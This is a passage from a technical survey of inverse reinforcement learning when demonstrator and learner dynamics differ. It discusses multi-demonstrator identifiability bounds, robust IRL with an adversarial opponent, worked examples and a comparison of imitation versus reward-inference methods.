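This test assumes that the designer knows both policies exactly. With a finite recording, the inferred reward can be completely wrong even when the two demonstrators pass the test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by giving their two-state world a second demonstrator, whose actions slightly affect the next state. The two demonstrators pass however small this effect is. Yet the negative of the true reward makes the first demonstrator's behaviour optimal and the second's almost optimal. In a third world, where an agent can choose to stay in the rewarding state, a learner with the negated reward tends to leave it.

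They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ between the two sets of shaping changes. The angle is zero if the sets share anything besides constants, and it grows as they become more different. If the inferred reward makes both demonstrators optimal to within δ, a learner that optimises it loses at most

δ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

under any dynamics, where η and σ are constants of the problem. At 10 degrees this bound is 66 times as large as at 90 degrees.

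The constants can make the guarantee very weak. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound includes the factor |A|^(2 + 1/(1−γ)), where |A| is the number of actions. For four actions and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, although a different randomness bonus avoids the exponential growth.

In the experiments, wind pushed an agent across a grid. One demonstrator had a north wind and the other an east wind, and each supplied between a thousand and a million recordings. The inferred reward was then tested with a south wind, and in a windless grid where the effects of the actions had been swapped around. As the theory predicts, the reward transferred better when stronger winds made the demonstrators' dynamics more different from each other.

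This reverses the usual advice for choosing demonstrators. Cao and colleagues' feasibility score favours demonstrators whose movements the learner can follow. Here, a useful pair of demonstrators differ from each other as much as possible, and neither has to resemble the learner.

A single demonstrator can still be enough when the new dynamics are close enough to the demonstrator's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss stays small in that case. Skalse and Abate's result about tiny changes doesn't contradict this, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards, and a small limit rules out pairs such as 100 and −98.5.

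### When the learner can't practise in the demonstrator's world

AIRL has to train its policy under the demonstrator's dynamics, because its discriminator compares the demonstrator's data with the learner's own runs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm likewise solves a reinforcement learning problem in each demonstrator's environment every time it adjusts the reward. A robot learning from a person cannot practise with that person's body.

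*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that practises only under its own dynamics. The learner receives the demonstrator's state distribution and searches for a state-only reward whose best policy under the learner's dynamics reproduces that distribution. The reward is then mainly a tool for matching states so, as with state matching, there is no exact solution if the learner can't produce the distribution.

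They compare this learner with one whose demonstrations come from its own dynamics. The loss in return from the mismatch is at most

γR_max d/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and d is the distance between the two dynamics. To find d, one adds up the differences in probability over all next states and takes the worst case over states and actions. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10. A mismatch that moves one percent of the probability to another outcome gives d = 0.02 and a possible loss of 1.8. On the line, any difference in gain gives the maximum distance, d = 2, and the bound rises to 180 and is useless.

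Viano and colleagues also construct an example in which the loss really is proportional to the distance. An agent chooses once between two actions. For the demonstrator, the good action has a 90 percent chance of leading to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a 10 percent chance of leading to a bad state, which gives −1 per step. The bad action always leads to the bad state. For the learner, the good action always leads to the good state, so to match the demonstrator's state distribution it must take the bad action 10 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9, its return is then 7.2, compared with 9 if it always took the good action.

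Their robust algorithm prevents this by adding an imaginary opponent, which takes control with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst action. In each round, the algorithm computes how often the learner and the opponent together visit each state, adjusts the reward to bring those visits closer to the demonstrator's, and retrains both policies. In the example, an opponent that acts 10 percent of the time accounts for all the demonstrator's failures. The learner always takes the good action, and without the opponent it earns the full 9.

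In general, the robust method's bound is looser than the standard method's, so the evidence that it does better comes mostly from experiments. In five grid worlds, Viano and colleagues made up to 20 percent of the demonstrator's moves random, and up to 10 percent of the learner's. As the demonstrator's noise increased, the standard method's return declined steadily, while the robust method's stayed closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward. When the demonstrator had little noise, the robust method was sometimes slightly worse, because its policy allowed for failures that didn't happen.

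The main results show the best of four values of α for each task, which a designer can't pick without knowing the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest estimating the demonstrator's dynamics and setting 1 − α to half their distance from the learner's. All the mismatches in these grid worlds were differences in random noise, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for a learner with a weak motor or a broken joint.

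### What each route needs and how it fails

| | SAIL and I2L | AIRL, state-only | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Viano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The demonstrated states still serve the goal | The true reward depends only on the state | The demonstrators share a reward and differ enough in dynamics | The dynamics differ only moderately |
| Recording | States | States and actions | States and actions from at least two demonstrators | States |
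| Practice | On the learner's body | Under the demonstrator's dynamics, then on the learner's body | Under each demonstrator's dynamics, then on the learner's body | On the learner's body |
| Typical failure | Copies detours and mistakes | Pursues a reward that is wrong in the new conditions | The same, if the demonstrators are too similar | Copies failures, or is too cautious |
| Can it exceed the demonstrator? | Not by design | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the opponent accounts for the demonstrator's failures |

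For one demonstrator and one learner, corrected imitation is usually simpler. It needs only one round of training, and the demonstrations can be recorded on a body that is unavailable for training. Reward inference becomes more attractive with each additional learner. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a variant of AIRL, trains new policies on AIRL's transfer tasks from the learned reward alone. SAIL and I2L would need the recording again for each new body.

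Unlike state matching, reward inference also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Skalse and Abate prove that a method that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong. It is safer to assume that better actions are more probable. The inferred reward then has the right optimal policies for any demonstrator that takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, but only if the method uses the demonstrator's true dynamics. On the line, a designer who wrongly assumed that the demonstrator had a gain of 0.6 would read the action 0.5 at position 0.5 as an attempt to reach 0.8.

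A wrong reward can take the learner further from acceptable behaviour than matching states too faithfully can. Faithful matching at least keeps the learner close to behaviour that once worked, although that behaviour may no longer be safe. A learner with a wrong reward will optimise it even if that means moving away from the demonstrated behaviour, and in the slippery grid it goes in the opposite direction. However, the freedom to depart from the demonstrations also let the disabled ant find a new gait and the point find the new opening in the maze. If the mismatch leaves the demonstrated states reachable and useful, as with a weaker motor, this freedom adds little and the risk remains. When the demonstrated route is blocked, corrected imitation offers little, so the risk of inferring a wrong reward may be worth taking.

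The existing experiments don't settle whether corrected imitation or reward inference performs better on the same task. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with other inferred rewards and with a GAIL policy that had not been trained on the new body. Viano and colleagues compared their algorithm with standard reward inference and with the true reward. SAIL and I2L outperformed AIRL on most altered bodies, but those tests used AIRL as an imitation method, training it on the altered body from the start. They did not first use it to infer a reward under the demonstrator's dynamics, which is the case its theorem covers.

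A fair comparison would give both approaches the same recordings and the same total amount of practice, including AIRL's practice under the demonstrator's dynamics. It would test bodies that can still follow the demonstrated path and bodies that can't, and train a policy on the true reward for each body to show what that body can do. It would also vary the number of new bodies, since the work of inferring a reward once should matter less as more learners reuse that reward.
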